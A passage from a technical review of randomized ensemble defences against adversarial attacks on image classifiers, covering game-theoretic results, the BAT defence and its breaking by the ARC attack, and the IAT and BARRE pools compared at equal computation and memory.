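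Each model alone has a risk of 100%, since the attacker can move every dog to 0 and every cat to wherever that model answers "dog". If the defender picks a model by coin toss, the attacker can still fool both models on every dog. But a cat moved to −1 fools only model 1, and a cat moved to +1 fools only model 2, so the risk falls to 75%.

If the attacker always moved cats to +1, a defender who learned this could switch to model 1 and label every cat correctly. An attacker who also tosses a coin gives the defender nothing to exploit. Neither side can then do better by changing only its own strategy, so the two strategies form a mixed Nash equilibrium.

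The main theorem generalises this by showing that the lowest risk a defender who randomises between models can guarantee when the attacker moves second equals the highest risk the attacker can guarantee when moving first. The theorem requires a bounded loss and a technical continuity condition, which neural networks with continuous activation functions meet. An exact equilibrium exists for any finite pool of models, and an approximate one exists in general, to any desired accuracy. Once the defender's mix of models is fixed, the attacker gains nothing by randomising, so the risk formula needs only one perturbation per input.

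The theorem does not imply that the best random defence is better than the best deterministic one. Meunier and colleagues left open exactly when randomness is necessary.

### Replacing the draw with a vote

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues answered much of that question for two classes. The defender can run all the models instead of drawing one, add up the probabilities of drawing those that answer "dog", and answer "dog" if the total exceeds a fixed threshold.

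Drawing a random threshold between 0 and 1 would give the same chance of each answer as drawing a random model. Knowing the threshold in advance would not help the attacker, because on a picture of a dog, the perturbation that lowers the total for "dog" the most is the worst one for every threshold. The pool's risk therefore equals the average risk over all thresholds, and at least one threshold must have a risk no higher than that average.

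With two equally likely models, the defender has only two rules to compare. The "either" rule answers "dog" if at least one model does, and the "both" rule answers "dog" only if both do. In the three-point example, the "either" rule has a risk of 100%. The "both" rule never answers "dog", so it gets every cat right and every dog wrong, for a risk of 50%. Choosing a model by coin toss has a risk of 75%, the average of the two, so the defender can do better by using the "both" rule.

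The same applies to the earlier pair of models with a risk of 54%. Suppose they separate cats from dogs, and two-thirds of the inputs in each of the five situations are dogs. On dogs, the "either" rule fails only if one perturbation fools both models, which happens 45% of the time. On cats, it fails if the attacker can fool at least one model, which happens 63% of the time. The "either" rule's overall risk is therefore 51%, compared with 57% for the "both" rule and 54% for random drawing.

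A vote requires running every model on every query, so random drawing can still be the better choice for a defender who can run only one. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the vote is the same kind of classifier as its members. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues give an example where the best linear classifier has a risk of 1/3 and tossing a coin between two linear classifiers lowers it to 1/4. The "both" rule for two linear classifiers marks out a wedge, which a single linear classifier can't do.

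If a family of classifiers contains the "either" and "both" rules for any two of its members, randomly mixing its members does no better than using the best one. The set of all possible classifiers meets this condition. So does the family in Pinot and colleagues' theorem, because the larger or smaller of two continuous scores is also continuous. The advantage that the theorem guarantees for mixing therefore disappears when the attacker faces no penalty.

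Networks of a fixed size generally don't meet the condition, so switching may help. But a larger network can contain both models and a small final layer that applies the better rule. With two classes, switching can therefore make up for models that are too small, though this doesn't prove that training would find the larger network's best weights.

### More than two classes

The argument about thresholds fails with more than two classes, and CIFAR-10 has ten. *The multimarginal optimal transport formulation of adversarial multiclass classification* (García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim, 2023) gives an example in which the best classifier must be random, even if the defender can use any classifier. *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues, 2025) studies which arrangements of data make this possible.

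In one example, five equally common inputs form a ring, each from a different class. The attacker can turn any two neighbours into the same picture, but no other pair. A deterministic classifier has to give each shared picture one label, so protecting an input means leaving both its neighbours open to attack. It can protect at most two of the five, which leaves a risk of at least 60%.

Suppose one model labels every shared picture with the clockwise neighbour's class and a second model uses the other neighbour's class. The attacker can fool either model on every input, but never both with one perturbation. All the inputs are therefore in R₁, and the two-model formula gives a risk of (100 + 100 − 100) / 2 = 50%, which is lower than any deterministic classifier can achieve.

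A ring of four offers no such advantage, because a deterministic classifier can protect two of the four and also reach 50%. The 2025 paper proves that randomness can beat every deterministic classifier only if the conflicts between inputs (pairs of different classes that the attacker can turn into the same picture) contain at least one of three structures:

- a ring of more than three inputs with no conflicts across it;
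- the reverse of such a ring, with conflicts and non-conflicts swapped;
- a group in which every two inputs conflict but no single picture is within reach of all of them.

As the ring of four shows, having one of these structures isn't always enough for random choice to lower risk. In the most favourable arrangements, the advantage of random choice approaches 50 percentage points. For example, if all pairs among 100 inputs conflict but no three share a picture, a deterministic classifier can protect only one input, while a random one can get each right half the time. This particular arrangement is impossible with the ℓ∞ budget used on CIFAR-10, because the allowed region around each image is a box, and boxes that all overlap in pairs always have a point in common.

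Any advantage of this kind also requires images of different classes to lie within twice the perturbation budget of each other. If a dataset has no such pairs, the best deterministic classifier already has zero risk. A gain from switching between networks would then come from the limits of those networks and their training, which a better single network could in principle overcome.

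## Boosted adversarial training and the attack that reversed its result

Boosted adversarial training (BAT) switches at random between an adversarially trained network and a second network trained to resist attacks on the first. Pinot and colleagues introduced it in 2020, alongside their theorem that random mixes outperform deterministic classifiers when the attacker is penalised for each change. They reported that BAT kept 55% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack at 8/255, compared with 42% for adversarial training alone.

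In 2022, two research groups independently broke BAT with better attacks, and its advantage over adversarial training disappeared. The attack in the original test targeted the average over the two networks, as EOT does. The AdvMS group used the same kind of attack, so the reasons that attack failed against BAT matter for AdvMS too.

### How BAT builds its pair

"Boosting" is a general name for methods that train models one after another, each on the cases that gave the earlier ones trouble. BAT applies the idea to attacks:

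1. Train one network adversarially, using 20-step PGD with a budget of 8/255. This is the robust network.
2. Attack the robust network on every training image and store the resulting adversarial examples.
3. Train a new network on the stored examples with their correct labels, using ordinary training. This is the partner network.
4. Answer each query with the partner network with probability α, and with the robust network otherwise.

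The examples in step 2 never change, so the partner network learns to resist attacks on the robust network but is never trained on attacks against itself. The later models in MULDEF also lacked this training.

Pinot and colleagues tried several values of α and used 0.2 for their main results. When Dbouk and Shanbhag rebuilt the defence for *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, a similar search consistently gave an α of about 0.1, so the robust network answered about 90% of queries.

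### Why the pair looked strong

An attack aimed at either network tends to fail on the other. The partner network has trained on perturbations made for the robust network and classifies most of them correctly. In the other direction, adversarially trained networks are hard to fool with perturbations made for ordinarily trained ones, as Mądry and colleagues' 86.0% result showed.

Pinot and colleagues reported large gains. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, accuracy under PGD rose from 26% to 40%. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under the strongest version of the Carlini–Wagner attack they tried rose from 35% to 53%.

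The comparison on CIFAR-10 slightly overstated BAT's gain. It compared a pair with 55% robust accuracy to a single network with 42%, but the pair contained a different network that scored 46% by itself. A pair built around the 42% network reached 52%. Adding a partner therefore raised robust accuracy by nine or ten points, not 13.

Pinot and colleagues tested the defence carefully by the standards of the time. They gave the attacker both networks and the exact probability of choosing each, so the attack could compute the true average instead of estimating it by sampling. They ran the attack for 100 steps from three random starting points and found that 200 steps did no more damage. They also confirmed that accuracy fell to zero as the perturbation budget grew, which is a common test for defences that only hide their gradients.

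All these checks test how well the attack maximises its chosen quantity, but none tests whether a perturbation that maximises that quantity also fools the pair as often as possible.

### Attacking a model that isn't in the pool

Dbouk and Shanbhag analysed this question for linear classifiers with two classes. For a pool of such classifiers, the gradient of the average loss is

$$g = -y\sum_i p_i\,\lambda_i\,w_i$$

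where y is +1 or −1 depending on the correct class, pᵢ is the probability of drawing model i, wᵢ is its list of weights, and λᵢ is the probability that it gives to the wrong class.

The sum is also a list of weights, so it describes another linear classifier. PGD on the average loss takes the same step as ordinary PGD against this averaged classifier. But the defence never uses the averaged classifier to answer a query. The averaged classifier's decision boundary may lie far from the real members' boundaries, and a perturbation that moves an input towards it may not cross any of theirs.

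The proof of this weakness uses two opposed classifiers. Suppose the input is a single number x, and a positive score means "cat":

- Model 1 has the score 1 + x.
- Model 2 has the score 1 − x.

The defence uses each of the two models half the time. The input is a cat at x = 0, where both models have a score of 1 and answer correctly. The attacker may change x by up to 2. Moving to x = 2 lowers model 2's score to −1 and makes its answer wrong, while moving to x = −2 makes model 1's answer wrong. Either change cuts the defence's accuracy on this input from 100% to 50%.

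PGD on the average loss finds neither. At x = 0, increasing x lowers model 1's loss at a rate of 0.27 and raises model 2's at the same rate. The gradient of the average loss is therefore zero, so the attack stays at x = 0 however many steps it takes, and the pool appears to have 100% robust accuracy.

This example proves that the attack is not guaranteed to succeed, but the failure depends on starting exactly where the gradients balance. From x = 0.1, model 2's loss would rise slightly faster than model 1's would fall, so the attack would move up and fool model 2. A random start would let the attack succeed in this example.

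Random starts can't help when the average loss is highest at the wrong input. For example, two models might have scores 1 − u and 1 − v, where the input values u and v both start at zero. The attacker can move the input an ℓ2 (straight-line) distance of at most 1.2.

| Change in (u, v) | Loss of model 1 | Loss of model 2 | Average loss | Models fooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.31 | None |
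| (1.2, 0) | 0.80 | 0.31 | 0.56 | Model 1 |
| (0.85, 0.85) | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 | None |

Using the whole budget on u fools model 1. Splitting it evenly gives the highest average loss within the budget, but both models still classify the input correctly by a small margin. An attack that perfectly maximised the average loss would therefore always choose the even split and fool neither model.

As this example suggests, random restarts did not strengthen the attack on real networks. Dbouk and Shanbhag measured 61.10% accuracy under averaged PGD on a BAT pair of small ResNet-20 networks. Accuracy was 62.80% with a random start and 62.95% with the best of ten random starts. With an ℓ2 budget, the corresponding accuracies were 69.21%, 69.28% and 70.14%. The attack selected the best of its ten attempts by average loss, so it kept the perturbation with the highest loss even when another would have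 fooled the pair more often.

### How ARC works

ARC, short for Attacking Randomized ensembles of Classifiers, never follows an average gradient. It works on one member at a time and judges each change by the pool's average accuracy. For a 90/10 pair, that accuracy can only be 100%, 90%, 10% or 0% on any one image. The attack goes through these steps:

1. Start with no perturbation, and put the members in order from the most to the least frequently used.
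2. For the next member, estimate the distance and direction to its nearest decision boundary.
3. Add a push in that direction to the current perturbation and rescale the result to the allowed size. If the boundary is within reach, make the push strong enough to cross it despite the earlier perturbation.
4. Calculate the pool's average accuracy on the new input. Keep the change unless accuracy has risen.
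5. Repeat from step 2 with the next member.

On the two opposed classifiers, ARC starts with model 1, finds its boundary at a distance of 1, and moves to x = −2. Model 1 is now wrong and accuracy is 50%. ARC then tries model 2, whose boundary lies in the other direction, and moves to x = 2. Model 2 is now wrong, but model 1 is right again, so accuracy is still 50%, the lowest possible, and ARC keeps the change.

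The distance in step 2 is exact for a linear classifier. A deep network has curved boundaries, so ARC treats it as linear around the current image. For each wrong class, it divides the correct class's lead in score by the fastest rate at which a perturbation could close it. Suppose "cat" leads "dog" by 2 points and "ship" by 3, and the attacker can close the gap to "dog" at 0.5 points per unit of change and the gap to "ship" at 1. The estimated distance is 4 for "dog" and 3 for "ship", so ARC perturbs the image towards "ship", even though "dog" has the higher score.

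These estimates are reliable only near the current image, so ARC goes through the whole pool repeatedly and recalculates them each time. Dbouk and Shanbhag used 20 rounds on CIFAR-10 and 20 steps for averaged PGD. With an ℓ∞ budget, ARC worked best when each step could be as large as the whole budget. Steps of that size can undo earlier progress in PGD, but ARC discards any step that raises accuracy.

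Checking every class is slow when there are many. On CIFAR-100, checking only the four highest-scoring wrong classes cut the running time from about 50 minutes to under four minutes and barely changed the measured robust accuracy, which was 17.45% instead of 17.32%.

Dbouk and Shanbhag proved that if every member of a pool of two-class linear classifiers labels an input correctly, ARC will find an allowed perturbation that fools at least one member whenever such a perturbation exists. Averaged PGD has no such guarantee. Even for linear classifiers, ARC may miss the best attack. If one perturbation would fool all five members of a pool, ARC is guaranteed only to fool at least one. ARC has no guarantee for deep networks, where the evidence for it is experimental.

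### What ARC found

Dbouk and Shanbhag compared averaged PGD and ARC on BAT pairs with different architectures and datasets, including SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers. The perturbation budget is 4/255 for ImageNet and 8/255 for the other datasets.

| Dataset and network | Robust network alone, PGD | BAT, averaged PGD | BAT, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 45.66% | 61.10% | 40.71% |
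| CIFAR-10, MobileNetV1 | 49.23% | 59.27% | 44.59% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 49.02% | 57.82% | 42.93% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 51.73% | 61.61% | 47.43% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-4 | 51.88% | 63.86% | 48.65% |
| SVHN, ResNet-20 | 53.55% | 65.99% | 52.01% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-20 | 22.29% | 33.37% | 17.45% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 24.33% | 35.92% | 19.54% |

Under averaged PGD, BAT appeared to add 8.8 to 15.4 points to the robust network's accuracy. Under ARC, every pair was 1.5 to 6.1 points less accurate than the robust network had been under PGD. The pattern was the same with ℓ2 budgets, where switching from PGD to ARC lowered the pairs' accuracy by 4.3 to 14.5 points.

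Part of the deficit comes from using different attacks on the pair and the single network. ARC is slightly stronger than PGD even against a single network. It lowered the robust ResNet-20's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 42.36%, so under the same attack the pair was 1.65 points worse, not 4.95. The evidence that BAT's apparent gain disappears is therefore much stronger than the evidence for exactly how much harm adding a partner does.

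ARC remained the stronger attack when Dbouk and Shanbhag varied the number of attack steps, the budget and the drawing probabilities. When they used ARC to choose the probabilities, the best setting was to use the robust network for every query, which is the same as adversarial training alone. The earlier choice of 90% had come from averaged PGD, so the flawed attack had affected the design of the defence as well as its score.

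ARC also greatly lowered the measured accuracy of pools such as DVERGE, whose models are trained to fail on different images, so the problem with averaged PGD isn't specific to BAT.

### Other ways to attack the pair

Because BAT uses the robust network 90% of the time, an obvious attack is to run ordinary PGD on that network and ignore its partner. On the CIFAR-10 pair of ResNet-20s, this attack reduces the robust network's accuracy to 45.66%. Even if the partner classified every image correctly, the pair's accuracy would be 0.9 × 45.66 + 0.1 × 100, or 51.1%. That is ten points below its accuracy under averaged PGD, which uses both networks.

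Dbouk and Shanbhag found that this attack beat every averaging method they tested when the robust network answered at least 80% of queries. ARC was stronger still. They also tested averaging the networks' output scores instead of their losses, as Pinot and colleagues had done for PGD, and found little difference.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Building Robust Ensembles via Margin Boosting*, independently broke BAT with attacks of their own.

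An attacker could also average the networks' output probabilities instead of their losses. This can work better because loss has no upper limit, so an attack can keep increasing the average loss by making a fragile network more confident in a wrong answer, even if the defence rarely uses that network. Averaging probabilities limits this effect because a probability can't fall below zero. In the invented example below, perturbation A narrowly fools the robust network, and perturbation B fools its fragile partner very confidently.

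| | Perturbation A | Perturbation B |
|---|---|---|
| Robust network's probability for the correct label | 0.41 | 0.61 |
| Partner network's probability for the correct label | 0.90 | 0.000006 |
| Average loss | 0.81 | 1.65 |
| Average probability for the correct label | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| Chance of fooling the pair | 90% | 10% |

An attacker who maximises the average loss chooses B and succeeds 10% of the time, while one who minimises the average probability of the correct label chooses A and succeeds 90% of the time. Averaging probabilities removes the incentive to keep attacking a network that is already wrong, but it isn't a complete solution, because the gradients for the two opposed classifiers would still cancel at x = 0.

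### A score above the possible maximum

Simple arithmetic would have shown that the 61.10% figure was wrong, without any new attack. Dbouk and Shanbhag attacked the partner networks directly in eight of the pairs, and the partners' robust accuracy was 0.00% in seven and 0.13% in the other. For the CIFAR-10 pair of ResNet-20s, the partner's risk was therefore 100%. The robust network's risk was at least 54.34%, since PGD had reduced its accuracy to 45.66%.

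Dbouk and Shanbhag proved a general bound in 2023 that implies any random mix of these two networks has a risk of at least 50%, half the partner's risk, whatever the drawing probabilities. The pair's robust accuracy therefore cannot exceed 50%, so 61.10% was impossible.

The actual 90/10 split gives an even lower limit. The test images fall into two groups:

- On at least 54.34% of them, the attacker can fool the robust network. The pair is then right at most 10% of the time.
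- On the rest, the attacker can still fool the partner, so the pair is right at most 90% of the time.

Together, these give at most 0.5434 × 10 + 0.4566 × 90, or 46.5%, so averaged PGD had overstated the pair's robustness by at least 14 points. At this split, even a partner that never failed on the same perturbation as the robust network could have added less than one point.

The original result fails the same test if its partner network was equally fragile. With a robust network at 46% and an 80/20 split, the limit is 47.6%, well below the reported 55%.

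An even split would raise the limit to 50%, but reaching it would require the networks to complement each other almost perfectly. By the two-model formula, an even split beats the robust network alone only if more than 45.66% of images belong to R₁, the group where the attacker can fool either network but not both at once. The attacker can fool the robust network on only about 54.34% of images, so R₁ would have to include about 84% of those images. Dbouk and Shanbhag attribute BAT's failure to this imbalance between the two risks.

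The bound also shows that ARC's result for the pair on SVHN is too high. ARC lowered the robust network's accuracy to 49.01% and the partner's to zero, so the pair's true robust accuracy can't exceed 50%, but its measured accuracy under ARC was 52.01%. ARC must have missed perturbations that would have lowered the figure by at least two points, and the other figures in the ARC column may also be somewhat too high.

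AdvMS pools equally robust networks, so it does not have the fragile partner that ruined BAT, and the bound allows much more improvement for such a pool.

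## The AdvMS recipe tested with a stronger attack

Random switching between equally robust networks, as in AdvMS, provably does no harm, but the theory doesn't show how much it helps. Dbouk and Shanbhag measured this in 2023 with an improved version of the ARC attack. On CIFAR-10, a pool of five adversarially trained ResNet-20 networks kept 45.77% accuracy, compared with 41.99% for one network. The gain was small, and a single larger network reached 46.22% with less training computation.

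### AdvMS under another name

Dbouk and Shanbhag call this defence independent adversarial training (IAT) and use it as a baseline for their own method. IAT follows the same three steps as Wang and colleagues' AdvMS.

The recipes differ only in how often the defence uses each network. AdvMS uses them all equally, while Dbouk and Shanbhag searched for the best probabilities. When they tested the CIFAR-10 pools with equal probabilities, robust accuracy was the same to two decimal places.

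Unlike the AdvMS group, Dbouk and Shanbhag used three standard architectures and untargeted attacks, and reported exact figures. They trained every network for 100 epochs with ten attack steps per image and a perturbation budget of 8/255, and kept the best intermediate version. The first network in each pool also served as the single-network baseline.

### How much switching added

The table gives robust accuracy at 8/255. The pools contain five networks, except for ResNet-18, where they contain four.

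| Network | CIFAR-10, one network | CIFAR-10, IAT pool | CIFAR-100, one network | CIFAR-100, IAT pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 41.99% | 45.77% | 17.69% | 19.65% |
| MobileNetV1 | 46.22% | 49.57% | 23.45% | 25.74% |
| ResNet-18 | 48.72% | 51.43% | 24.15% | 26.73% |

Switching added 2.7 to 3.8 points of robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 2.0 to 2.6 points on CIFAR-100. Clean accuracy changed by less than a point in every case, because a random pool's clean accuracy is the average of its members'.

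The same two researchers found a similar gain a year earlier, in an appendix to *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*. They trained eight ResNet-20 networks with an ℓ2 budget, each with a robust accuracy of about 62%, and picked one at random with equal probability. Robust accuracy rose as the pool grew, but a pool of eight was less than three percentage points better than a single network. They urged anyone proposing a new way to train a pool to compare it with independently trained networks.

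### What the stronger attack changed

Dbouk and Shanbhag attacked the IAT pools in several ways on CIFAR-10.

| Pool | PGD on average loss | PGD on average probability | ARC | ARC in random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 49.31% | 49.34% | 46.73% | 45.77% |
| MobileNetV1 | 52.94% | 52.91% | 50.68% | 49.57% |
| ResNet-18 | 54.50% | 54.49% | 52.42% | 51.43% |

Averaged PGD overstated the IAT pools' robustness by 3.1 to 3.5 points, compared with 20 points for the BAT pair of ResNet-20s. The IAT pools have no fragile member that can dominate the average loss, which explains both the smaller error and why averaging probabilities instead of losses made almost no difference.

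PGD also overstates the robustness of a single network, so this error doesn't mean that averaged PGD exaggerates the benefit of switching by three points. In the BAT experiments, a single robust ResNet-20 was 3.3 points less accurate under ARC than under PGD. If the networks in the IAT pools behave similarly, PGD and ARC would show about the same gain from switching. The AdvMS tests, which also followed average gradients, may therefore have measured the gain roughly correctly while overstating the robustness of both defences.

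The original ARC goes through the members from the most to the least frequently used. When the defence uses them all equally, this order is arbitrary, but ARC still repeats it in every round and so favours some members. Dbouk and Shanbhag randomised the order, which lowered robust accuracy by about another point (last column of the table). This change doesn't affect a single network, so it reduced the measured gain from switching by 20% to 27%, and a better attack on pools might reduce it further.

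Accuracy is also much lower when the attack targets the whole pool instead of one member. Jasser and Garibay's ten adversarially trained ResNet-18s kept 61.70% accuracy when AutoAttack targeted one of them, about ten points more than the four ResNet-18s here. The two groups trained their networks differently, so the attack may not explain the whole difference.

### Why the gain is far below the limit

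Each of the five ResNet-20s has an adversarial risk of about 58%. Under the bound for random pools, switching among them could lower the risk to 11.6% at best. The pool's measured risk is 54.2%, so switching achieved about 8% of the reduction that the bound allows.

Part of the shortfall comes from errors on clean images. These small networks misclassify about 26% of unaltered images, and a pool's adversarial risk can't be lower than its clean error rate. Switching could therefore have reduced the risk from 58% to 26% at most, and it achieved about 12% of that reduction.

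Transfer accounts for the rest. The five networks have an average robust accuracy of 42.1%, and the pool has 45.8%. The 3.7-point difference is the average matching penny gap, which measures how much robust accuracy rises because the attacker has to use one perturbation against all the networks. An image's gap is 20 points for each network the attacker misses but could have fooled with a different perturbation. The average gap could therefore come from 18% of images with one missed network each, or from fewer than 5% of images where every network needs its own perturbation.

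If ARC's figures are accurate, in both cases a single perturbation fools every network that can be fooled on a given image, for at least two-thirds of the images where the attacker can fool at least one network. Different starting weights evidently don't give adversarially trained networks very different weak points.

Testing with transferred perturbations would have suggested a much larger benefit. With the transfer rate that Mądry and colleagues measured, the formula for an attacker who targets one network predicts that switching among five networks adds 11.4 points. The ResNet-20 pool gained only a third of that against an attacker who targeted all five.

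### Searching for the best drawing probabilities

Drawing networks with equal probability works well when they are equally robust, but a pool may contain weaker ones. Dbouk and Shanbhag's search starts with equal probabilities and attacks the pool again in every round. It multiplies each network's failure rate by a step size, subtracts the result from that network's probability, and adjusts the probabilities so that they add up to one and none is negative. The step size shrinks each round, and the search keeps the best mix it finds.

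Suppose a pool has four networks, each chosen with a probability of 25%, and the attack fools three of them on 50% of images and the fourth on 70%. With a step size of 0.2, the search lowers the first three probabilities by 10 points and the fourth by 14, which leaves 15%, 15%, 15% and 11%. Adding 11 points to each brings the total back to 100% and gives the first three networks 26% each and the fourth 22%. The search then has to repeat the attack, because an attacker who knows the new probabilities gains less from fooling the fourth network and may choose different perturbations.

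The risk is a convex function of the probabilities, so the search can't get stuck at a mix that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. For example, if two mixes both have a risk of 50%, any blend of them has a risk of 50% or less.

Optimised probabilities made a difference only for networks trained with MRBoost, a method from the paper in which Zhang and colleagues broke BAT. MRBoost trains networks to work together as a deterministic ensemble, but Dbouk and Shanbhag also tried drawing them at random. In a pool of five MobileNetV1 networks, robust accuracy fell from 46.22% for the first network to 33.40% for the fifth. Drawing all five with equal probability gave 48.05% on CIFAR-10. Optimising the probabilities meant drawing each of the first four 25% of the time and never using the fifth, and this raised robust accuracy to 48.91%.

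The effect was larger for four ResNet-18s on CIFAR-100. Two of them had a robust accuracy of only about 16%. Drawing the four networks with equal probability gave 24.04%, slightly less than the first network's 24.15%, while the optimised mix reached 25.65%.

These cases also show that the rule of thumb that a fifth network's risk should be at most 1.25 times the fourth's can fail. The fifth MobileNetV1 had a risk of 66.6%, only 1.1 times the fourth's, and was still useless. The rule assumes an ideal pool in which no perturbation fools two networks. In a real pool, most perturbations transfer, so a new network has to be much closer to the others in robustness to be worth using.

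### Training each network against the pool

Dbouk and Shanbhag's own method tries to reduce transfer during training. They call it BARRE, for Boosting Algorithm for Robust Randomized Ensembles:

1. Adversarially train the first network in the usual way.
2. Copy the latest network's weights into a new network and add it to the pool.
3. For each batch of training images, attack the whole pool, including the new network. Then adjust only the new network's weights so that it classifies the perturbed images correctly.
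4. Every ten epochs, update the drawing probabilities. With more than three networks, this requires the search above. Smaller pools have so few candidate mixes that BARRE can check them all.
5. After 100 epochs, freeze the new network and return to step 2.

The new network learns to resist the perturbations that work best against the pool, so fewer perturbations should fool every member. The attack also targets the new network, which keeps it from becoming as fragile as BAT's partner network.

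The matching penny gap again separates the members' average robustness from the gain due to their different weak points. On CIFAR-10, the two parts are:

| Network | IAT, average member | IAT, gain from differences | BARRE, average member | BARRE, gain from differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 42.1% | 3.7 points | 39.8% | 7.5 points |
| MobileNetV1 | 46.4% | 3.2 points | 42.3% | 7.6 points |
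| ResNet-18 | 48.6% | 2.8 points | 46.0% | 6.1 points |

BARRE at least doubled the gain from differences between members, so transfer between adversarially trained networks can be reduced. But its members were 2.3 to 4.1 points less robust on average, which cancelled most of the improvement. The BARRE pools reached 47.35%, 49.91% and 52.13%, only 1.6, 0.3 and 0.7 points above the IAT pools. On CIFAR-100, the advantage was between 0.2 and 1.8 points. Dbouk and Shanbhag report one figure for each pool and no spread across repeated training runs, so the smallest of these differences may be due to chance.

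BARRE also raised clean accuracy, from 80.99% to 83.54% for the ResNet-18 pool. Longer training may explain this, since each new network starts from its predecessor's weights. The fourth ResNet-18 had in effect trained for 400 epochs, compared with 100 for each IAT network.

Dbouk and Shanbhag trained one pair of ResNet-20s with averaged PGD in step 3 and another with ARC, the stronger attack. The pair trained with ARC was more robust on training images but much less robust on test images. Dbouk and Shanbhag suspect that what a network learns from ARC's perturbations doesn't carry over to new images. BARRE therefore trains with averaged PGD and uses ARC only for the final test.

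### Where the gains flatten

Dbouk and Shanbhag report BARRE's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for each pool size.

| Networks in the pool | ResNet-20 | MobileNetV1 | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.99% | 46.22% | 48.7% |
| 2 | 44.38% | 48.32% | 50.51% |
| 3 | 45.41% | 48.75% | 51.57% |
| 4 | 46.44% | 49.38% | 52.13% |
| 5 | 47.35% | 49.91% | – |

With ResNet-18, the added networks brought successive gains of 1.8, 1.1 and 0.6 points, each a little more than half the previous one. If that pattern continued, all further networks together would add less than one point.

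In the ResNet-20 series, by contrast, the second network added 2.4 points and the next three added 1.0, 1.0 and 0.9, so the gains had not faded by the fifth. The MobileNetV1 gains also held at around half a point after a large first gain. However, differences of a few tenths of a point mean little here, since on CIFAR-100 the ResNet-20 pool fell from 21.41% with four networks to 21.11% with five.

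Counting networks one by one also makes any pool's gains appear to flatten, because the second network doubles the pool while the fifth enlarges it by only a quarter. Going from one ResNet-18 to two added 1.8 points, and going from two to four added 1.6. For ResNet-20, the same two doublings added 2.4 and 2.1 points. The gain per doubling shrinks only slightly, but two doublings are too few to show whether the curves keep rising. To count as escaping the plateau, the pool must also improve faster than a single network given the same resources.

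### Equal computation per query

Switching does best when the defender can run only one small network per query. A pool of five ResNet-20s that uses one at a time takes 81 million arithmetic operations to classify an image, the same as a single ResNet-20. The pool is about four percentage points more robust with IAT and five with BARRE.

A deterministic ensemble has to run all its members. The next table compares BARRE with MRBoost for pools of four networks on CIFAR-10.

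| Network | MRBoost, operations per query | MRBoost, robust accuracy | BARRE, operations per query | BARRE, robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 324 million | 46.34% | 81 million | 46.44% |
| MobileNetV1 | 1.2 billion | 49.36% | 312 million | 49.38% |
| ResNet-18 | 4.4 billion | 52.15% | 1.1 billion | 52.13% |

With four networks, BARRE and MRBoost are equally robust and need the same memory, but BARRE takes a quarter of the computation per query, while MRBoost keeps 0.6 to 1.5 points more clean accuracy. With two or three networks, MRBoost is 0.2 to 0.7 points more robust, but its robustness gains almost nothing from the fourth.

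A defender could instead use MRBoost's computation to run one larger network. Four ResNet-20s trained with MRBoost need 324 million operations per query. One MobileNetV1 needs 312 million, reaches almost the same robust accuracy (46.22%), and has a clean accuracy two points higher. Dbouk and Shanbhag conclude that larger networks make the best boosting methods obsolete for defenders who want both robustness and efficiency.

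### Equal training computation

The same larger networks are a harder baseline for random switching to beat. Training an IAT pool of five networks takes five times as much computation as training one. BARRE takes more, because each attack step has to go through every network in the pool so far. With ten attack steps before each update of the new network, training two networks takes about 2.9 times as much computation as training one, four take 9.5 times and five take 14 times. These figures exclude the search for the probabilities of drawing each network.

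These ratios, combined with the number of operations each architecture needs, give a rough comparison on CIFAR-10:

| Defence | Training computation (one ResNet-20 = 1) | Operations per query | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-20 | 1 | 81 million | 73.18% | 41.99% |
| One MobileNetV1 | 3.9 | 312 million | 79.01% | 46.22% |
| Five ResNet-20s, IAT | 5 | 81 million | 73.90% | 45.77% |
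| Four ResNet-20s, BARRE | 9.5 | 81 million | 75.95% | 46.44% |
| One ResNet-18 | 14 | 1.1 billion | 80.96% | 48.72% |
| Five ResNet-20s, BARRE | 14 | 81 million | 76.28% | 47.35% |

With the same training computation, one ResNet-18 is 1.4 points more robust than five ResNet-20s trained with BARRE, and almost five points more accurate on clean images. One MobileNetV1 beats five ResNet-20s trained with IAT on both measures, with about a fifth less training computation. A defender who can run the larger network on every query should therefore train it instead of a pool of ResNet-20s.

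The choice is less clear for a pool of larger networks. Five MobileNetV1s trained with IAT reach 49.57%, 0.85 points above one ResNet-18, but take about 1.4 times as much training computation. A single network trained with that much computation might close the gap. The networks also differ in design as well as size, so the comparison is imperfect.

### Equal memory

A fair test at equal memory compares a pool with a single network that has as many weights as the whole pool. Grefenstette, Stanforth and colleagues (2018), in *Strength in Numbers*, ran this test with deterministic ensembles of two networks. They widened a wide residual network until it had about twice as many weights, then compared it with two networks of the original size on CIFAR-10 under a 500-step PGD attack at 8/255.

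| Defence | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| One adversarially trained network | 44% |
| One network with twice as many weights | 47% |
| Two networks trained separately, outputs averaged | 47% |
| Two networks trained together as one model, outputs averaged | 52% |

Two separately trained networks, as in AdvMS, did no better than one network with as many weights as the two combined. Picking one of the two at random for each query would halve the computation, but this result gives no evidence that it would also make the pair more robust than the larger network.

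Training the networks together added five points, though part of that gain may reflect a weak attack. When Grefenstette and colleagues attacked a four-network version more thoroughly, its robust accuracy fell from 52% to 49.7%.

Networks trained this way also make a poor pool for random switching, because each learns to rely on the others. When attacked separately, the four networks kept 34.4%, 43.9%, 38.7% and 23.7% accuracy, an average of 35%. Their clean accuracy averaged 65%, compared with 87.6% for the whole ensemble, so drawing one at random would lose 22 points of clean accuracy. Random switching would also have to add nine points of accuracy under attack, through differences between the networks, just to match the most robust one.

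### What stronger networks might gain

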